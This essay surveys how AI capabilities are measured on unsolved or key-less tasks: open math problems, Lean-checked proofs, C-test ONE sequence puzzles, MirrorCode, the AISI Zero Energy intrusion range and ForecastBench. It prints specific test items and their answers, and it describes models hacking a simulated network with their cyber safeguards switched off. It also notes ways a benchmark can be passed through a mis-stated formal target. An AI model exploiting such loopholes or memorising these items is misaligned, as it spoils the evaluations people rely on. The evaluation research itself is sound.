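| Correct answers that pass | 45 | 14 |
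| Wrong answers that pass | 98 | 108 |
| Share of passing answers that are correct | 31% | 11% |

The most successful model got answers past the screen for 15% of the 500 UQ questions. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People were able to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten, or 11%. Six of the ten were in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist.

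The table shows that the screen may have worked as well on UQ as on the exam. The same error rates would produce the 11% that people found if only about 4% of the models' answers were correct. The screen also passes only 34% of correct answers, so it rejects about 19 for every ten that reach a human reviewer. These rates are approximate, partly because the exam's answer key contains many errors.

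Screening therefore saves experts some reading but can't replace them. Nie and colleagues also found that the ranking of five models changed erratically depending on which screen they used, so they rank models only by answers that people have confirmed. They publish the questions and answers on a website for experts to review, and mark a question as resolved when a correct answer is confirmed. The count of ten is from August 2025, when o3-pro accounted for at least four, so it doesn't show how many questions current models could solve.

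### FrontierMath Open Problems

People have much less to check if a program can recognise a correct answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark built on this principle, FrontierMath Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and a board of three mathematicians reviewed them. Each problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. For the pilot set, contributors guessed how long the most capable mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement.

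One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so no computer could try them all. Checking a proposed grid only requires comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in moments.

Some checks are less conclusive because a program can gather only strong numerical evidence. For example, if a system factors certain large integers faster than anyone believes possible without a new method, it has probably found one, but the checking program has not proved that the method always works.

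In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Another problem solved that month asks whether a particular group of symmetries, called M23, can arise from an equation with rational coefficients. Epoch AI at first classed it as solved by humans, because the people who solved it could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several. Even when the programs can certify a solution, people still have to decide who deserves credit for it.

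The change log also shows that the reviewers misjudged some problems. Epoch AI removed two because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions, and another because it was not notable enough. In March it removed one more because it judged that no solution would be worth publishing, and that problem's page includes an AI-generated solution. The decision may have been right, but a problem is easier to dismiss once somebody has solved it. If Epoch AI removes solved problems more readily than unsolved ones, the record will understate what AI has done.

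### 4,000 problems and 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results that amounted to a much larger test. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The model produced 722 manuscripts, which solved or made substantial progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of these results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. A solvability filter would have removed all of these problems, because nobody had solved them.

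The number of problems tried, 4,000, matters as much as the 372 results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls earlier AI discoveries "a numerator without a denominator", because developers announced their successes without disclosing how many problems they had tried. The October release gives a denominator, but the 9% combines full solutions with partial progress and depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

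Including unsuccessful problems also raises the estimate of computing used per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each unsuccessful problem used the same amount, the total was the equivalent of 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In mid-November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still counted only three retractions. That is 0.4% of the release, but it is a minimum because specialists need time to read hundreds of papers. None of the three was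 among the roughly 45% of papers that came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. When Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the definitions and axioms, provided the proof uses no extra axioms and no "sorry", the keyword that lets a writer leave a gap. Nobody has to understand the proof or even find it plausible. Lean's developers found a bug this year that could have let a false proof through, but such bugs are rare.

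Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one that people meant. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

If the task is to prove this statement, no model can succeed. But some benchmarks also accept a disproof, so a model could get credit for settling a famous problem by pointing out that 0 + 0 = 0. A mistake in one line of the task can make an extremely hard problem trivial, and Lean will accept the answer because it is correct for the problem as written.

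Somebody who knows Lean would notice this error at once. Other statements are much longer, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. What that proof establishes depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right may be that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence here because mathematicians already accepted the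 theorem, but a new result would not have that support.

Fidelity is already a practical problem with the October release. Xena checked 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted every paper with Lean code as a machine-checked solution would have been wrong about one time in eight.

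The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. The theorem is then still true if its formal statement is right, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The formal proof is enough for a benchmark that tests only whether a model can prove a theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper also need its argument to be sound.

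Epoch AI says it wrote a separate checking program for each of its open problems partly because of these difficulties. It wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean, and to test mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs. But most of its programs can only check a proposed object, not a proof that no such object exists.

### The exponent that experts expected to be 2

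Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. For large n-by-n matrices, the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as a power of n. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with n = 10,000 would take about 100 million steps with an exponent of 2, and about a billion with an exponent of 9/4.

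Suppose an exam in 2025 had asked for this exponent, with the experts' best guess as the answer key. If the right answer were 9/4, the grader would have marked it wrong and given credit to any model that repeated the common view. Asking two more experts, as GPQA's designers did, would probably not have helped, because independent reviewers who catch each other's slips can still share a mistaken belief. A careful designer would leave an open question out of such an exam, so the danger is greater where experts don't realise that the question is open.

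A proof checker avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on what anyone expects. A proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 would need both a method that achieves 9/4 and an argument that no method can do better. Lean could check both parts if they were written formally. A program that only tests proposed methods couldn't confirm the second.

Expert expectations can also affect which open problems a test includes. Epoch AI excluded problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That consensus was right. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models settled the hypothesis on 20 November. A mistaken consensus would let impossible tasks into the test. If the true exponent of matrix multiplication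 were 9/4, finding a method with an exponent of 2.2 would be impossible, but the task would seem sound to many experts.

### Why failures are hard to interpret

A model may fail to prove a conjecture because the conjecture is false. The conjecture may also be undecidable, meaning that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. Or it may be true and provable, but too hard for the model or for the computing time allowed.

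Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its open problems have no solution that its programs could accept. On a set of 50, a system that solved every solvable problem would therefore probably score between 30 and 45, and nobody could tell from its score that it had reached the ceiling. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, identifies the same weakness in tests that ask for an object that may not exist.

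FrontierMath Erdős removes part of this uncertainty by accepting either a proof or a disproof in Lean. Its 68 problems come from the collection associated with Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed many questions. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

These scores are too low to separate the systems reliably. A system with a 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight. Some of the other 66 problems were also within reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page listed 17 of the 68 as solved by late October, and all 68 had been open about two months earlier. A low score on this test shows what a system did with $300 per problem, and a larger budget, another method or a newer model may produce a much higher score.

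Nobody knows the difficulty of an open problem in advance, and its age is a poor guide because some problems get far more attention than others. Contributors to Epoch AI's pilot set estimated that two to four mathematicians had seriously attempted some of its problems, and 50 to 100 had attempted others. A 40-year-old problem that three people have tried may have an easy solution they missed. Attention also affects which problems AI is tested on. As of August 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). These problems are neatly stated and collected in one place, so success on them may not carry over to less tidy parts of mathematics.

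Each problem can also be used only once. After a solution appears in public, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI retires the problem. Solutions to two of the open problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) were published before the paper was finished.

Removing solved problems from a test makes later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a model solves the 20 easiest of 100 open problems, and the designers remove them. A stronger model that could have solved 40 of the original 100 now solves 20 of the remaining 80. The score rises only from 20% to 25%, although the stronger model can solve twice as many problems. Designers could correct for this if they knew how hard the problems were, but they usually find out only when somebody solves them.

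People still choose the questions, even when they can't answer them. Bloom selected the 68 Erdős problems from 652 and sits on the board for FrontierMath Open Problems. He acknowledges in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that mathematicians' tastes differ widely. FrontierMath Open Problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where programs can more easily check the answers. A system much better than people at developing new theories, or at finding important questions nobody had asked, could get little credit for it on any of these tests.

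### Why success gives only a lower bound

A single checked solution to an open problem shows that the system can do at least that much, even if it fails on hundreds of others. If the formal statement is right, the result doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. The failures don't set an upper bound on the system's ability, because the same system might succeed with more time or a better prompt.

Evaluators still need to rule out memorization, since the model may have learned an overlooked solution from an old paper. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution was already in the literature, because ordinary research also combines known techniques. If people guided the work, the result is a lower bound on what they and the AI could do together, and the AI's share may be unclear, as with M23.

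djbinder concludes that leading AI systems have become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. For speed and breadth, the October release is strong evidence. No mathematician could produce results on 372 problems, in fields from geometry to computer science, with a few hours' thought on each. It is harder to say whether the model can solve problems that the best mathematicians could not solve given plenty of time. Nobody has paid a group of them to spend months on a random sample of the 4,000 problems, so there is no human baseline for the release as a whole. The best evidence comes from problems that many leading mathematicians have seriously tried to solve, and few have a longer record of such attempts than the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Even there, the solution came from a mathematician working with Claude, so it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

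## C-test ONE, hard puzzles certified by a weaker model

Unsolved questions can be as hard as a designer likes, but they have no answer key. An examiner can get both difficulty and an answer key by starting from the answer. For example, the examiner can multiply two large prime numbers, keep them secret and ask for the factors of the product. Because the answer is planted, the examiner can mark the task without being able to solve it.

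RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes, is a real task of this kind. It belongs to a series of challenges that gauge the security of RSA encryption. Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Lu posted one 130-digit factor on X, and anyone could confirm it with a single division. The factor did not reveal how Lu had found it, which is the question behind Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

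Planted answers have two weaknesses as tests of reasoning. First, a solver may succeed through computing power rather than reasoning. Factoring RSA-250, the previous record, took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). Second, the answer may be private information, like a number in a sealed envelope. An examiner can mark guesses at the number, but a wrong guess doesn't measure the guesser's ability. A good planted puzzle has to contain enough evidence for a capable solver to work out the answer.

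### Sequences with a hidden rule

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, José Hernández-Orallo of the University of Cambridge tries to build hard puzzles that a weaker model can certify. His test, C-test ONE, consists of inverse problems, which ask for the cause behind an observed result. An AI model writes a rule and follows it to produce a sequence. The examinee sees the beginning of the sequence and has to continue it. Following the rule is usually much easier than discovering it.

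One of his examples begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so the next term is Albania.

The original C-test, from 1998, used letter sequences produced by very simple computer programs. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports that the test gave sensible results with people. But a simple program contains no information about the Mediterranean, so it would have to list the countries one by one. C-test ONE therefore expresses its rules in English and measures them with a language model, called the reference model.

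### Difficulty in bits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. C-test ONE uses these probabilities to calculate the cost of a rule p, given the observed terms x:

c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the i-th token of the rule. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 takes six. A rule whose three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/64 takes 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 bits. A rule takes few bits when the model gives its tokens high probabilities, as it tends to when the observed terms already suggest the rule.

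The difficulty of an item is

Kt = min over p of [c(p | x) + log₂ τ(p)]

The minimum is over every rule or hint p that leads the reference model to the right continuation, and τ(p) is the number of tokens the model generates to reach it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised the original Kt for ordinary programs.

The formula describes a search. At most about 2ᶜ rules can be encoded in c bits or less, because each has a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ and the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Trying them all for τ steps each takes up to 2ᶜ × τ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is c + log₂ τ. Each extra bit doubles the maximum number of steps, so ten more bits multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

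### Ruling out other continuations

Any short sequence fits many rules. "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so it would be unfair to accept only one answer.

C-test ONE therefore requires items to be unquestionable, meaning that every near-minimal rule that fits the visible terms must give the same continuation. A rule is near-minimal if its complexity exceeds that of the simplest rule by at most a margin δ. To exclude rules such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, except Albania", Hernández-Orallo sets δ to the complexity of the simplest exception clause, which is 20.6 bits for his main reference model.

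Showing more terms also helps. A rival rule can always list the visible terms and then continue differently, but each added term increases the information needed to specify that list, while the true rule needs the same amount as before. The test compares these amounts without showing the sequence to the reference model, since a model given the terms can copy them with almost no extra information.

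### One item from start to finish

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules. For item 0123 it alternated between Michelin star tiers, basic tastes and days of the week.

The sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The next two tastes are salty and bitter, and the fifth, umami, first appears as the 14th term.

The same model, without access to its earlier work, followed the rule again and reproduced all 70 terms, which made the item valid. It then wrote shorter versions of the rule, along with rival rules that fit the opening terms but continue differently.

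Measured with the reference model, Qwen3-14B, the shortest version of the rule took 131.5 bits, so any rival of up to 152.1 bits would block the item. With five terms visible, a rival that simply repeated them took 138.9 bits and blocked the item. With 13 visible, the shortest rival found took 165.0 bits, so the item passed.

To certify the item, Qwen3-14B had to produce the next 20 terms from the first 13 and a hint:

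| Hint | Cost | Correct terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 of 20 |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 bits | 0 of 20 |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 bits | 20 of 20 |

The visible terms include only four tastes, and without the number the model went back to "sweet" after "bitter". The successful run took 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits and brings Kt to 41.8 bits.

Twelve models then saw the 13 terms without a hint. Each had three attempts to give the next five terms, and all five had to be right. They succeeded in 14 of 36 attempts. The most common wrong answer again cycled through four tastes.

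That answer may be as defensible as the official one. The composing model wrote a rival rule with four tastes, but its wording took too many bits to block the item. A shorter wording might have blocked it. Adding "5" to the hint took less than one bit, so adding "four" to the full rule with the fewest bits would probably take far fewer than the 20.6 bits allowed. If so, the item is questionable by the test's own definition.

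### How many items survived

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 151 |
| Valid: the rule gives the same sequence each time | 107 |
| Unquestionable under Qwen3-14B | 71 |
| Certified by Qwen3-14B | 51 |

Qwen3-14B has 14 billion parameters and runs on a single modest graphics processor. Hernández-Orallo estimates that rebuilding a set of 100 valid items would cost about $140 in Gemini calls. By comparison, METR could spend more than $300,000 timing people on 50 long tasks. Because new items are cheap, a designer can replace old ones before they end up in training data.

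Item 0084 shows how a weak model can certify a puzzle that stronger models can't solve. Its terms pair snooker balls with numbers: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, and so on. For the fourth term, brown is worth 4, and 4 × 4 = 16. The square of 16 is 256, whose digits add up to 13. Adding the position, 4, gives 17, which is reversed to give 71. If the reversed number were even, it would then be halved. Qwen3-14B failed without a hint but produced all 12 required terms when given the full rule. The twelve examinees saw 60 terms but not the rule, and none succeeded in any attempt.

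Certification still filters puzzles by the reference model's ability. The model only has to follow a rule, not discover it, but rules with many steps are also harder to follow. Qwen3-14B certified 40 of the 50 unquestionable items with up to three operations, and 11 of the 21 with more. The smaller Qwen3-8B certified none of its 14 items with five or more operations. A weak model can therefore certify puzzles it can't solve, but it fails to certify many of the most complex ones.

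### What the twelve models scored

Success fell steadily as Kt rose:

| Kt in bits | Items | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). This is good evidence that the examiner can predict which items will be hard before any strong model has tried them. Item response theory can't do that, because it infers difficulty from results.

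The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. The number of characters in the rule as first written already gives a correlation of −0.68, and leaving out the running time changes the result by only 0.01. But on the harder half of the items, Kt predicted the strongest models' results better than length did (−0.48 against −0.31).

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten models in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, ability and index score had a rank correlation of +0.76. Some of the Claude results are hard to attribute to one model because refused requests went to a substitute. For Claude Fable 5.1, the substitute gave about two fifths of the replies.

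GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model examined. Its fitted success rate drops below one third at 190 bits, and the range from there to the hardest certified item, at 380 bits, contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten in most of its attempts, a share of 20% with a 95% interval from 3% to 56%. The test could probably detect a stronger model, but with so few items it could not measure the improvement precisely.

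### What a bit means

The reported Kt is an upper bound, because an untried hint may give a lower value. For an item about month names spelled backwards, the pipeline left two promising hints untested because it runs only a few candidates per item. Their bit counts suggest that the reported value is a few bits too high. Larger errors can occur when the reference model lacks some knowledge. Two items above 190 bits have rules that spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these items in 61% and 78% of attempts, and a longer search for hints lowered both Kt values.

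The scale also changes with the reference model. The item with reversed months is at 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The examinees rank almost identically under all three, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so the ranking is much more dependable than the number of bits.

The range above GPT-5.6 Sol is also less dependable. It shrinks from 190 bits to 9 when Phi-4-reasoning is the reference model, and it disappears with Qwen3-8B, which certified no puzzles that were hard enough. A better reference model could extend the range because it could follow longer rules, but each new reference model changes the scale.

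Bits also don't measure the work that examinees actually do. Success falls below one third at 123 bits for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and at 171 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If bits did measure that work, the 48-bit difference would mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash does about 280 trillion times as much search. It can't be doing that much more work, so it must be making better guesses about which rules to consider. Kt instead describes a search that relies on the reference model's guesses.

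### Computing power and private information

C-test ONE partly answers the objection that planted answers reward computing power. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook compares the effort of factoring RSA-260 to trying every 74-bit key. In Levin's terms, factoring it takes a short program with a very long run, so nearly all the difficulty is running time. In C-test ONE, the reference model could use at most 12,000 tokens, so running time adds no more than 13.6 bits to the difficulty. The rest is the bits needed to specify the rule. No computer could try 2³⁰³ rules for the snooker item, so a solver would have to infer the rule from the visible terms.

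The visible terms may not contain enough evidence to work out the rule. For the snooker item, seeing 60 terms reduces the number of bits needed to specify the rule only from 303 to 290. The average success rate was 22% on the 16 items whose visible terms reduce that number by less than a tenth, compared with 86% on the 15 items that Qwen3-14B could continue without a hint. The hardest items are therefore largely sequences that reveal little about how they were made. Nobody knows whether an ideal reasoner could solve them all. Hernández-Orallo did not test people, so the results don't show how any of the models compare with humans.

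An encrypted sequence can have a low Kt even though reasoning about its terms is useless. "Encrypt the counting numbers with the key 'zebra'" is a short rule that a computer can follow quickly, but its output looks random. The present test excludes such items only because the reference model can't carry out the encryption without tools. If designers gave it a code interpreter so that it could certify harder rules, these items could enter the test.

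The hardest item in the test, at 380 bits, already seems to depend on private information. Its rule cycles through four lists of four Christmas-themed words, spells each word backwards and adds its position. The 13 visible terms include "silent", "jingle" and "deck" from the last list, apparently the first words of carols. The correct answer requires "joy" as the fourth. "Hark" would fit equally well, and a rule containing it should take about as many bits, so the item doesn't seem unquestionable. The search missed this alternative because it considered only rival rules that differ at the next term, and "joy" comes two terms later. Only one of 36 attempts matched the key. Without this item, the range above GPT-5.6 Sol would shrink from 190 bits to about 113.

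Hernández-Orallo checked the battery after the examination and found three other certified items with a simpler reading than the official one. One begins "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The answer key goes back to "mary", but the examinees continued the nursery rhyme. Removing such items strengthened the correlation between difficulty and success to −0.84. He suggests using the reference model's unaided continuation as an extra rival. That would help with the nursery rhyme, but an item can still pass if the model that writes the rivals and the model that checks them both miss the same reading.

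### From sequences to research

Science has many inverse problems, such as inferring what lies underground from measurements at the surface. A model that could find the rules behind very obscure sequences might be better at that kind of inference.

But the sequences contain no measurement error, and each follows a rule that somebody wrote in a sentence or two. Researchers have to decide what to measure, notice when the data are wrong and sometimes invent concepts that no existing language expresses concisely. They can also run an experiment to choose between two rules, whereas an examinee has only the terms it is given. The leading models had at most 16,000 tokens per attempt, far less than a serious research effort would use. Hernández-Orallo proposes games and other interactive tasks as the next step, which would test some of these skills. So far, he has compared C-test ONE only with an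 index of other benchmarks, so its link to research ability is untested.

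## Tasks marked by their outcome

The puzzles in C-test ONE need a hidden rule and a reference model that can follow it. Neither is necessary when a task's result shows whether the solver succeeded, as a win does in chess. Three recent tests use such tasks in programming, computer security and forecasting.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The model has to rebuild each of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The programs range from small Unix tools to software for cryptography, data compression and bioinformatics.

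The model gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. If the documentation doesn't explain how a command treats an empty file, the model can run the command on one to find out. Because the model can check the program's behavior this way, Epoch AI can set very large tasks and still consider them fair. Models taking SWE-bench had no such way to discover the function names that hidden tests required.

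A marking program runs the model's version on hundreds or thousands of test cases and compares its output with the original's. A task counts as solved only if the outputs match exactly on every test. According to Epoch AI, an average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so a program that merely stored the answers to the visible ones would fail.

The best-known task is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt it. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Opus 4.7 later rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251.

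The "weeks" are Epoch AI's estimate. It believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, but it gives no measured time. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so Opus 4.7 was between 6 and 49 times as fast. MirrorCode also did less to relieve METR's shortage of long tasks than METR had hoped. A reply from METR's side to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* explains that the new tasks turned out to be unlike those already in METR's suite.

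The best AI versions of gotree pass 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but it counts as a failure under the strict rule that every test must pass. If a rebuilt program handled 99.9% of cases correctly and its errors were independent, it would have only a 14% chance of passing all 2,000 tests. An AI can therefore score low even when its programs handle almost every case correctly.

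Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that by the time the full paper appeared, models had produced a perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs and a version scoring over 99% for four more. These counts use the best run by any model, so they are higher than any one model's usual performance. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% in June 2026 and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Stronger models have come out since, so 56% is probably out of date.

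MirrorCode scores a model on how closely it reproduces a program that people have already written. It can show that a model does this work faster or more cheaply than people, but not that the model can write software beyond human ability. If the tests cover an error in the original program, a model that corrects the error loses marks, like the chess program that finds a better move than the grandmasters.

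The original program also determines what the software should do, whereas in ordinary work somebody has to decide that. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) names the preference for easily graded tasks as one reason benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. It gave models some of Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on such tasks, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

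### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them without human help. In its earlier networks, the designers left a weak route for the model to find. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

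The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a harder network with no planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the models received one goal, to gain control of the network's research section, and no instructions on how to reach it. Evaluators can check whether a model has gained that control even if they knew of no route beforehand.

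Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

A filter that required a known solution would have excluded Zero Energy, because the network serves its purpose only while its designers know of no way in. The institute could have paid experts to break in first, but designers trying to build a secure network would have closed any route the experts found.

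As with unsolved mathematical problems, a failure on such a test is hard to interpret until some model succeeds. The Astra models' success shows that the task was possible, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures reflect its limits with the time, tokens and prompts it had.

The models worked under conditions that differ from a real attack:

- The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use.
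- Automated security software was running, but no defenders were watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.
- The network was small, with no cloud systems and no real users.

The network's small size could have made the task easier or harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network offers fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The lack of defenders clearly made the task easier, because an attack that any security team would have noticed earned the same mark as a stealthy one. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", but it is unknown how the models would do against a defended network.

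Both Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy every time they finished, so success rates can no longer separate them. But GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as its predecessor and cost about two fifths as much. Recording the time and cost of each success therefore keeps a test useful for longer once models begin to pass it every time.

The results can't show whether the models are superhuman attackers. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months the institute spent building the network. As Thesis9 notes, that compares passing the test with building it. A human baseline would require skilled attackers to try the same network, with the same starting access and a stated amount of time.

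### ForecastBench

Nobody knows next month's share prices yet, but anyone can look them up in a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions about future events like this to compare AI models with people. According to Epoch AI, market questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and dataset questions are generated automatically from databases of, for example, economic statistics. The system collects new questions and results every night. Models can't have learned the answers in training because the events haven't happened yet.

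Forecasters give a probability for each event, and the benchmark marks each forecast with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p = q, so honest forecasts score best on average. The second comes from chance in the event itself. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. The best possible forecast gets the best average score even if no person could make it, so human ability doesn't limit what the score can measure.

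Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, once led the best models by 0.017 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated that gap with about a year of AI progress and extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For two xAI systems, the figures were 15% and 16%. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI having pulled ahead.

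Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The latest models and those superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. For example, a score of 0.10 is better on questions where forecasters average 0.13 than on questions where they average 0.11. Errors in the adjustment could easily matter when the gap is as small as 0.017. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

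The mix of questions also affects how AI compares with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) criticizes people for citing a preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity, because it left out market questions. In April, superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better).

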